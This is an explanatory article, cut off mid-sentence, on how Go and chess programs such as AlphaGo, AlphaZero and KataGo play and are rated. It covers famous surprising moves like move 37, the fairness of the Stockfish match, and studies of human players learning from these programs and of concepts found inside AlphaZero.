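# Non-human skill in Go and chess programs, the simple tactics that defeat them, and what both say about benchmark scores

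## How do Go and chess programs play, and how is their strength measured?

The strongest Go and chess programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, and in ordinary play they beat every human professional. In Go, such programs have found moves that no expert would have considered. The most famous is move 37 in the second game of DeepMind's AlphaGo against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yet the same kind of program loses to a plan that a beginner can counter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, but lost to human amateurs.

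### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black moves first. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent occupies a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A player who loses track of one large group can therefore lose the game on a single move.

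*Eyes* make a group safe. An eye is an empty point, or a small cluster of them, that a group encloses completely. An enemy stone that fills an eye has no liberties, so the move achieves nothing (most rule sets forbid it) unless it takes the group's last liberty and captures the group. A group with only one eye is in danger because the opponent can fill all its outside liberties and then play in the eye. Two separate eyes prevent this, because filling either one leaves the other open. A group that has two eyes, or a sure way of making them, is *alive*. A group that can't make two eyes, break out, or capture the stones around it is *dead*, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. Sometimes two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. They then race to capture each other, and the number of liberties each has usually decides which one wins.

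A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White also gets a fixed bonus for moving second, called *komi*, which is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

People finish a game of Go by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. Programs usually play under the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules, which count stones left on the board as alive even if they could not escape capture. The version that Wang and colleagues used with KataGo removes only stones inside provably safe enemy territory. Another rule, *superko*, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

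When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and begins with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, by custom nine at most. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How a program chooses a move

Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so no program can work through them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) makes the problem smaller with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numbers (parameters) that training adjusts. A *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, which is high for moves that are likely to be good. A *value network* takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. Later programs merge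 the two into one network with two outputs, but the two jobs and their names remain distinct.

A program can play from the policy network alone, by taking the move with the highest probability. It plays far better with *tree search* (in full, Monte Carlo tree search), which uses both networks to look ahead. The search goes in rounds:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows a line of moves through positions that it has already examined, choosing at each step the move with the highest score under the formula below.
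2. When the line reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree and runs the networks on it once, which gives move probabilities and a value.
3. That value goes back up the line and updates the average value of every move on the way.

One round is called a *visit* (papers also write "playout" or "simulation"), and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches. After its last visit, AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, plays the move that received the most visits.

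The formula in the first step decides where the effort goes. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version. For a candidate move *c*,

$$\text{score}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, and N(c) is its number of visits. The sum under the root is over all candidate moves. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, and the second adds a bonus for moves that have a high policy network probability but few visits.

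To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.40 and 60 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.62. Move B has a lower value of 0.50 and a probability of only 0.05, but because it has had just 2 visits, its score is about 0.68. The next visit goes to B. If the new position beyond B has a low value, say 0.35, B's score drops to about 0.59 and the search returns to A. A move with a policy probability of 1 in 2,000 gets a bonus of only about 0.006, so the search may make hundreds of visits without trying it. Tree search can therefore correct a poor initial estimate, but mostly for moves to which the policy network gave more than a tiny probability.

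Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, was of an older kind. It examined about 70 million positions a second, evaluated them with rules that experts had written by hand, and judged a move by the best reply to it. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second and judged a move by averaging its value network's evaluations of the positions that could follow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large number of positions. But if the network misjudges every position in a line in the same way, the errors don't cancel and the average is wrong too.

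### How self-play trains both networks

*Self-play* means that a program learns from games against itself. AlphaZero starts with random parameters, so its first games are close to random as well. It chooses the moves of both sides by tree search, with 800 visits a move, and plays on until the rules produce a result. Each position of the finished game then supplies two targets. Training shifts the policy network's probabilities towards the shares of visits that the search gave to each move, and shifts the value network's estimate towards the actual result. Silver and colleagues write both aims as one quantity for training to make as small as possible:

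$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The result *z* is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the value network's estimate of it. The vector **π** gives each move's share of the search's visits, and **p** gives the policy network's probability for each move. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large.

The loop improves play because the search looks ahead, so it usually ranks moves better than the policy network that guided it. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, it produces in a single step roughly the ranking that had taken 800 visits, and the next search starts from that better ranking. AlphaZero trained this way over 21 million games of Go and 44 million games of chess.

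The value network is harder to train because each game yields only a win or a loss, with no indication of where the mistakes were. KataGo reduces this problem by also predicting the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu explains that misjudging a corner then produces an error in that corner, instead of a vague signal spread over the whole position. KataGo's input also marks the stones whose groups have one, two or three liberties, which is Go-specific help that AlphaZero lacked. Both programs mix random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search so that training covers a wider range of moves. Even so, nearly all the positions they learn from are ones that two copies of the same player would reach.

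### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. The program was the first to defeat a human professional on the full-sized board, as Silver and colleagues reported in January 2016.

Unlike its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games. Its only input was the black and white stones, and it used a single network in place of its predecessor's two (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. AlphaGo Zero cannot have copied its moves from people, which matters for any argument about these programs' strange moves.

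AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, lost only 8 of its games against the leading shogi program Elmo, and won 60 to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

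DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so others rebuilt it. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. Leela Zero, an open project, trained over several years on many computers online. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, also started from random play. It passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Its training continued, and it had used more than 15,000 processor-days by the time Wang and colleagues attacked it. Because anyone can download KataGo and play millions of games against it, most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of Go programs concerns KataGo. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training with limited computing power, still uses AlphaZero's loop as its framework and KataGo as its closest model.

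### Elo ratings and the word "superhuman"

Chess federations and programmers measure playing strength with *Elo ratings*, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts a score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and player B has R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

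A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, and equal ratings give 0.5. After a game or tournament, each player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Ratings are therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who have met directly or through common opponents. Each rating is also a single number, so it can't represent a player who beats the champion but loses to amateurs.

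In practice, "superhuman" has meant stronger than the best people in ordinary play, and the evidence has often been indirect. AlphaGo Zero was called superhuman because it beat AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion, and AlphaZero because it beat other programs. These results don't show how well a program would do against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it.

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of KataGo's strength. They started from ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits a move had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. From this they inferred that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, which put its rating about 400 points above that of the top-ranked player, then rated 3845. They added 150 points for a later version of ELF OpenGo, then used match results and fitted curves to estimate the rating of KataGo's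 strongest network of 2022. The table below gives their estimates, and the last column is calculated from them with the Elo formula.

| KataGo's search per move | Estimated Elo | Expected score against the top-ranked human |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | about 2738 | 0.002 |
| 8 visits | about 3063 | 0.01 |
| 512 visits | about 4500 | 0.98 |

Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. Results from the online server KGS are roughly consistent with this, since copies of a slightly older KataGo network playing without search ranked alongside Europe's top 100 players there. Wang and colleagues place the superhuman range above 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 for the strongest network of December 2023. Ten million visits take more than an hour on a fast home computer, so even 128 take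 only a fraction of a second.

These thresholds are uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that twenty wins out of twenty are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. Their chain of comparisons also assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to the next, which their own experiment contradicts. Still, each doubling of visits in the table adds about 240 points, so an error of a few hundred points would move the threshold by a doubling or two. That would leave it well below 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo lost nearly all its games to their trained opponent.

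### From a score to an ability

A rating summarises results, and people use it to infer an ability. Specialists in testing call the ability that a test is meant to measure the *construct*. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so it is a property of the conclusion, not the score. For example, a chess rating of 2400 is good support for concluding that a player will average about 0.91 points per game against players rated 2000, because the rating comes from games much like those. The rating alone doesn't support the much larger claim that she would find a good move in any legal position, including kinds that never arise in tournaments. Observing which lines she calculates and what she says when she thinks aloud might provide some of the missing support. This is *response-process evidence*, which concerns how a person or program solves the items of a test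 rather than whether it solves them. Two players with the same rating may differ a good deal in how they play if one works out her openings at the board and the other has memorised them.

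## Which moves looked wrong to experts, and why did they come to count as skill?

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four of the five games. Lee held 18 world titles and the highest professional rank, 9 dan, and had predicted that he would win by a landslide. Professionals commented live on every game, so they judged the program's moves before anyone knew who would win. Several times they thought a good move was a mistake. In the fourth game AlphaGo made real mistakes, and those also looked strange.

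### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. It placed move 37 on the right side of the board, diagonally next to a white stone that Lee had just played and one line further from the edge. Players call this a *shoulder hit*. It presses the enemy stone down towards the edge. The defender extends along the side and takes the territory underneath, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. The wall scores little by itself, but it has *influence*, meaning it helps its owner in later fights nearby.

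Whether this is a fair trade depends on how far from the edge it happens. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) quote a saying among Go players that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory, and the second gives only defeat. Teachers therefore recommended playing the shoulder hit on the third or fourth line, against a lower stone. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, against Lee's stone on the fourth. A defender encloses two empty points under each new stone when extending along the third line, and three when extending along the fourth. By the standards of 2016, that was too much solid territory to give up for a wall.

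Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, was commentating in English. According to a Manning textbook on Go programming, he did a double-take on air and briefly took the stone off the demonstration board, as if to check that he had put it in the right place. Other viewers suspected that the person placing stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Lee was away from the board, smoking on a terrace, according to *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* in the *American Go E-Journal*, which recounts the scene from a film about the match. When he came back, he thought for 12 minutes before replying. The next day Redmond still could not explain "the mechanics of it". Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

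The same page gives move 37 a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring. This is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play there, so it measures how unusual the move was, though people often repeat it as if it measured brilliance. A pointless move in an empty corner of the same board might well have had an equally small probability.

Recent KataGo networks, by contrast, give move 37 a policy probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's first network. The figures differ because AlphaGo's first network was trained to predict human moves, while KataGo's networks are trained to predict the choices of KataGo's own search. The 25% is also evidence that finding the move doesn't take enormous calculation, contrary to a common view. No capture depends on the move, and the positions that can follow are fairly easy to foresee. The hard part is judging whether those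 positions will be good 50 or 100 moves later, which a modern network can estimate without any search.

### How much did the move gain?

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played move 37 as AlphaGo did. Later, stronger networks also rate the move as good, but they rate several alternatives about as highly and do not rate Lee's reply as a mistake. Their estimate of who is winning hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it.

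An engine's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so even a perfect move leaves it roughly unchanged, and a steady estimate doesn't count against AlphaGo's move. But a move is decisive when the alternatives lose ground, and here they did not. This is hard to reconcile with *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), in which DeepMind's chief executive calls the move decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. That may be true, but a stone in the open centre often ends up close to some later fight, and the later fights would have gone differently if AlphaGo had chosen one of the equally good moves.

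The rest of the game is better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than move 37. The *American Go E-Journal* reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's estimate had put it confidently ahead from the midway point, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was leading. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was ahead, but An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, thought the lead had changed hands several times. If Lee and the program were right, AlphaGo was judging the whole board better than the commentators were, and it would probably have continued to do so without move 37.

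By the next day, players were working out reasons for the move. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, traced the move to two earlier AlphaGo stones, moves 15 and 29. Professionals would normally have played move 15 much later, and only after an extension along the bottom. With both stones on the board, the shoulder hit made sense of the whole area, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there.

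### Slack moves and sacrificed stones

Other moves looked wrong because AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning, while human players use the score as a guide and don't like to give points away. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in game 2, move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. An suggested afterwards that people should perhaps read AlphaGo's slack-looking moves as "a declaration of victory".

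In a later game that Baker and Fan describe, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, despite the saying that playing there leads to defeat. The stones gained only four points of territory and gave White strength and influence. But they also kept two groups of white stones apart, and AlphaGo then reduced White's influence from the top and bottom until it had a winning position. Baker and Fan write that most players would have rejected the sequence immediately.

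Some odd moves have no hidden plan behind them, as Game 5 against Lee shows. AlphaGo, playing White, had a promising fight in the lower right when it made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed its own group. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, wrote the official commentary with expert analysis by two 9-dan professionals. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Game 5*, call the choice foolish for a player seeking the best move, but report that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. White was not behind on the whole board, and the dead stones made possible a move at 60 that would otherwise have failed. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%.

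Fan suggests that this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was playing for, but he says it may also have missed a chance to settle the game on the spot. Hassabis said AlphaGo made a bad mistake early on, and DeepMind's own team was convinced for most of the game that the program was misjudging the position. AlphaGo won after 280 moves. Most likely, it made an ordinary error and was good enough to win anyway.

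### Game 4 and move 78

Lee won only the fourth game, playing White. He took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, then invaded there. By move 76, commentators were beginning to think his position was lost. Move 78 was a *wedge*, a stone placed directly between two black ones. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional, called it divine. Redmond said the move was brilliant and enabled Lee to win, according to Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*.

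Professional analysis suggested that Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo should not have worked. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a discussion on a Go forum, compares the analyses that professionals published in the following hours. AlphaGo answered the wedge on one side, which let Lee's trapped stones break out. Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional commenting for the American Go Association, and a Chinese professional both looked at a reply one point away, and neither could find a good continuation for Lee after it. Another analysis still gave Lee a close game, so there is some doubt about how badly the wedge fails. Lee said at the press conference that he had searched for another move, found none, and was bewildered by the praise.

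DeepMind's page gives move 78 the same 1-in-10,000 chance as move 37. The Goethe-Institut, in *Machine learning*, explains the figure as the predicted share of people who would have tried the move. The program's move 37 was sound but had good alternatives, while the human's move 78 was probably unsound and had no good alternative, so how surprising a move is doesn't show how strong it is.

The figure did affect the search, though. Uberdude, a strong amateur in the same forum discussion, pointed out that few of AlphaGo's look-aheads would have included such an unlikely move before Lee played it. The KataGo formula given earlier shows why. A probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a move a bonus of about 0.035 at a position with 100,000 visits, but only about 0.0035 at a position with 1,000. (AlphaGo's formula had other constants, so these sizes are only illustrative.) When a program chooses its own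 move, all its visits go through the current position, so even an unlikely candidate may get a trial. The opponent's possible replies are further down the tree, where each position gets a small share of the visits. This may be how a program can find a very unlikely move of its own and still overlook an equally unlikely one by its opponent.

That explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it still misjudged the position once the stone was on the board and it could search from there directly. At move 79 it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate didn't collapse until move 87. It then played a series of very bad moves until move 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, under a rule to resign when its estimate fell below 20%.

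David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, recognised moves 87 to 101 as typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. They probably have the same cause as the slack moves in won games, which is that the program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. When every sensible line loses, keeping the score close doesn't improve that chance, so the program plays moves that work only if the opponent overlooks the obvious reply.

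The long misjudgement before move 87 was a different sort of fault, one that DeepMind knew about in advance. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, calls such faults *delusions*. In the *Communications of the ACM* article *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he described them as persistent holes in the program's evaluation that led it into mistakes. Before the match, the team had found that a delusion developed in about one game in five and could last for tens of moves, so Silver predicted a 4–1 result. The team later collected 100 such positions, and AlphaZero, after enough self-play, evaluated all of them correctly without special training. Successive training runs from new random parameters removed the same delusions in roughly the same order. This is good evidence that self-play repairs the type of hole AlphaGo had, but the test could include only holes that somebody had already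 noticed.

### AlphaZero's chess

By the time AlphaZero appeared, strong chess programs had been available for two decades, and players were used to surprising moves with a concrete tactical point. AlphaZero's moves still surprised them because the point was often too far ahead for anyone to calculate.

Chess players count *material* by giving each piece a rough value: a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. A player who gives up material normally expects to win it back within a few moves or to get an attack on the king. Silver told *Communications of the ACM* that AlphaZero often gives up a lot of material for a long-term advantage, which chess players can find quite shocking.

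The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues prints ten of AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish, and one of them shows most of its style. Playing White, AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening to get its pieces out quickly. From move 31 it pushed its rook's pawn, the one on the edge of the board, to h6, close to the black king. Beginners learn to be careful with such advances because they take time and can weaken a player's own king. In this game the pawn stayed on h6 to the end and guarded a square that Black badly needed.

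On move 45 AlphaZero attacked the black queen, which retreated into the corner behind that pawn. Two moves later AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, then put its other rook on the queen's only escape diagonal. By the usual count Black was now four points ahead, with a queen, two rooks and six pawns against a queen, a rook, a bishop and four pawns. But the black queen could not move without being lost. Stockfish shuffled its other pieces, gave up the queen for a rook on move 56 and lost four moves later. The material count included 9 points for a queen that was doing almost nothing in the corner.

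In *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Silver describes another game, in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for itself, while AlphaZero's evaluation favoured AlphaZero. Silver attributes the disagreement to Stockfish's human-written rules, which made it hard for the program to evaluate unfamiliar kinds of position. He calls AlphaZero's evaluation unthinkable by the norms of chess.

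Strong players were less inclined to find AlphaZero's chess alien. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, wrote in a December 2018 *Science* editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, that he was pleased to see a dynamic, open style like his own. In his view the program prioritised active pieces over material, whereas people had expected perfect machine chess to consist of dry manoeuvring and draws.

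Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, studied AlphaZero's games at length with DeepMind's cooperation. Their book *Game Changer* (2019) sorts its play into themes a club player can follow, including advancing the rook's pawn, securing advanced squares for pieces, and making sacrifices to gain time or space. Sadler compared the experience to finding the secret notebooks of a great player of the past. All these ideas exist in human chess, but AlphaZero was unusual in how often it relied on them, how early it began, and how much material it would give up.

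### Was the match with Stockfish fair?

In December 2017, some people thought AlphaZero had beaten a handicapped Stockfish, in which case the praise for AlphaZero's style would mean little. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the match conditions were strange. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, an ability its developers had put much work into. It ran on many more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory to store the positions it had examined, and the version was a year old. Romstad expected a match under normal conditions to produce many more draws. Others objected to the hardware, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's special-purpose processors for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used.

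A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published the peer-reviewed version in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, which reports a new, much longer match. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the results, the final one with the Elo formula.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
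| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score per game | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Rating lead that this implies | about 100 points | about 52 points |

AlphaZero was still clearly ahead. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against a Stockfish with a strong library of openings, and from opening positions common in human play. These results address the complaints about time, memory, version and openings. They also confirm part of what Romstad said, since the share of draws rose from 72% to 84% and the implied lead fell by about half.

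The objection about hardware is harder to settle because there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of processor. AlphaZero stayed ahead with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so its margin did not depend on a small advantage in computing power. Outsiders could not repeat the matches because DeepMind did not release the program. The closest to an independent check came from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method on ordinary graphics processors. It beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019.

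### The grounds for calling it skill

People accepted these moves as skill mainly because the programs won. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee was weaker evidence of superior strength than it felt, because a given side would do at least that well almost one time in five against an equally strong opponent. The next version of AlphaGo then won 60 online games out of 60 against professionals, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 60–0 record rules out a true win rate below 94%. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews a player who doubts that Ke could have won a single game and describes later programs giving professionals a two-stone handicap.

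The programs' wins are about the strongest evidence there is that they play better than people in ordinary games, but they are poor evidence about any particular move. AlphaGo placed more than a hundred stones in game 2, and its win doesn't show which of them helped and which, if any, were mistakes.

Explanations do address particular moves, but they are the weakest of the grounds. Once a move has won, people look for its purpose, and in a game as rich as Go they usually find one. Move 78 was called divine, then judged probably unsound within about a day. The official match commentaries, announced as "exhaustive analysis" in the *American Go E-Journal* article *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016), also draw on AlphaGo's own estimates of its chances, and in game 4 such an estimate stood at 70% just as the program was going wrong. Fan's report that the estimate barely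 moved as AlphaGo lost a group in game 5 shows that the program did not rate the loss as a disaster, but that rating could have been wrong.

An explanation of a move is worth more if it could have been proved wrong. The case against move 78 is a specific reply and the lines that follow from it, so anyone with a board can look for a mistake. Nobody can check the case for move 37 that way, because it rests on a judgement about the next hundred moves. An explanation also gains support if people can use it. Baker and Fan mention that Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, tried one of AlphaGo's new corner sequences in a tournament game and won, though one game is weak evidence.

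The best evidence available for a single quiet move is how other engines evaluate it. KataGo chose move 37 without learning from AlphaGo's games or from human teaching. It can also estimate the value of the alternatives, and those estimates are why the move is no longer considered decisive. But KataGo's training and search are much like AlphaGo's. If those methods tend to produce a particular error, both programs may make it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

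Chess offered a stronger test because Stockfish in 2017 and 2018 was developed independently of AlphaZero's method. Its handwritten evaluation function valued sacrifices differently from AlphaZero's, and playing out the games tested those valuations. AlphaZero lost six of the thousand games in the *Science* match. The same comparison would be weaker evidence today because Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network for evaluation in 2020 and have since trained it partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method. When current engines rate a pawn sacrifice by AlphaZero highly, the rating may therefore partly reflect that training.

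## Can people learn from the way these programs play?

If the programs' unfamiliar moves contain real knowledge of the game, people should play better after studying them. Go professionals have had AlphaGo's games since 2016 and free programs of similar strength since 2017, so any effect has had time to appear. In chess, researchers have tried to extract individual ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters.

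### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that most learning from programs takes place. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move is then

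$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win chance after KataGo's move} - \text{win chance after the human's move})$$

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo gives its own choice 54% and the player's 51%, the player's move scores 97.

The average score hardly changed for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected, and then began to climb in 2016 and 2017. The comparison adjusts for who was playing, so the rise doesn't just reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones.

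To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and earlier departures score higher. The score tends to fall over the decades because the collection of recorded games keeps growing, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

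The new moves also got better. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on average after AlphaGo, while the first new move of a game improved by 1.11. Before AlphaGo, such a move was 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, and afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, 0.60 points a move would add up to roughly 18 points in KataGo's estimate. The effect on real results would be smaller, since people still make many mistakes later in the game.

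Players probably learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen, because memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of their improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, although 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices.

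### What the Go study leaves open

In this observational study, nobody assigned some professionals to train with programs and others without them, so anything else that changed professional Go around 2017 may have contributed. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better moves or only accompanied them.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another study by Shin's group, in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is consistent with the programs causing the improvement, although soldiers may also have had less time for Go. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 749,190 moves from around the public release of a strong program and found the largest gains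 early in the game. *Computers and chess masters* also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

A harder problem is that the professionals were learning from KataGo, which scored their moves, and from similarly trained programs. If these programs overvalue a certain kind of position, players who adopt that preference will score higher without playing better. Leaving out the moves that match KataGo's choice doesn't remove the problem, because KataGo also scores the rest. The scores are most trustworthy in the kinds of position professionals usually reach, because programs have beaten professionals in those positions.

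### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People can learn more easily from a program whose network represents some of the same concepts they use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in a network trained without human games. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

When a network processes a position, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to recover a concept from them. The researcher first writes a function that computes the concept directly from the board, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The probe then predicts that value from the activations z of one layer:

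$$g = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the chess network. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. As baselines, they also tried to recover each concept from the raw input and from a network with random parameters. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on these baselines, self-play must have made the information easier to read.

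They repeated this for every layer and for networks saved at many points over a million training steps. The concepts included parts of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation and 116 functions they wrote themselves. Probes recovered many of these concepts at least partly, such as whether the player is in check and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

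To find out which concepts mattered for judging a position, the researchers also approximated the value network's output with a weighted combination of six Stockfish scores. Material and space had a measurable weight by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) appeared after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. The pieces' relative values settled near the textbook ones after 128,000 steps.

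Before he saw any of these results, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he thought had only a crude understanding of material. He thought the version from 64,000 steps understood king safety better, and the one from 128,000 was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. Human beginners also start by learning the values of the pieces, so AlphaZero's early progress resembles theirs.

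A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Probes could recover Stockfish's score for imbalance, the mix of pieces on each side, from early layers, yet that score had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network. The later layers may only be choosing a move, or they may contain concepts the researchers didn't test for.

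### How to extract an idea that people may not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's later layers for ideas that people might lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and represented it as a list of numbers **v**, one for each activation in a layer. They scored how strongly a concept is present in a position by multiplying **v** and the activations **z** entry by entry and adding up the results, written **v**·**z**.

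They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because whatever separates two such strong players is likely to be advanced. In each position, tree search produces a preferred line of moves along with other lines that it rated as worse. The method then solves

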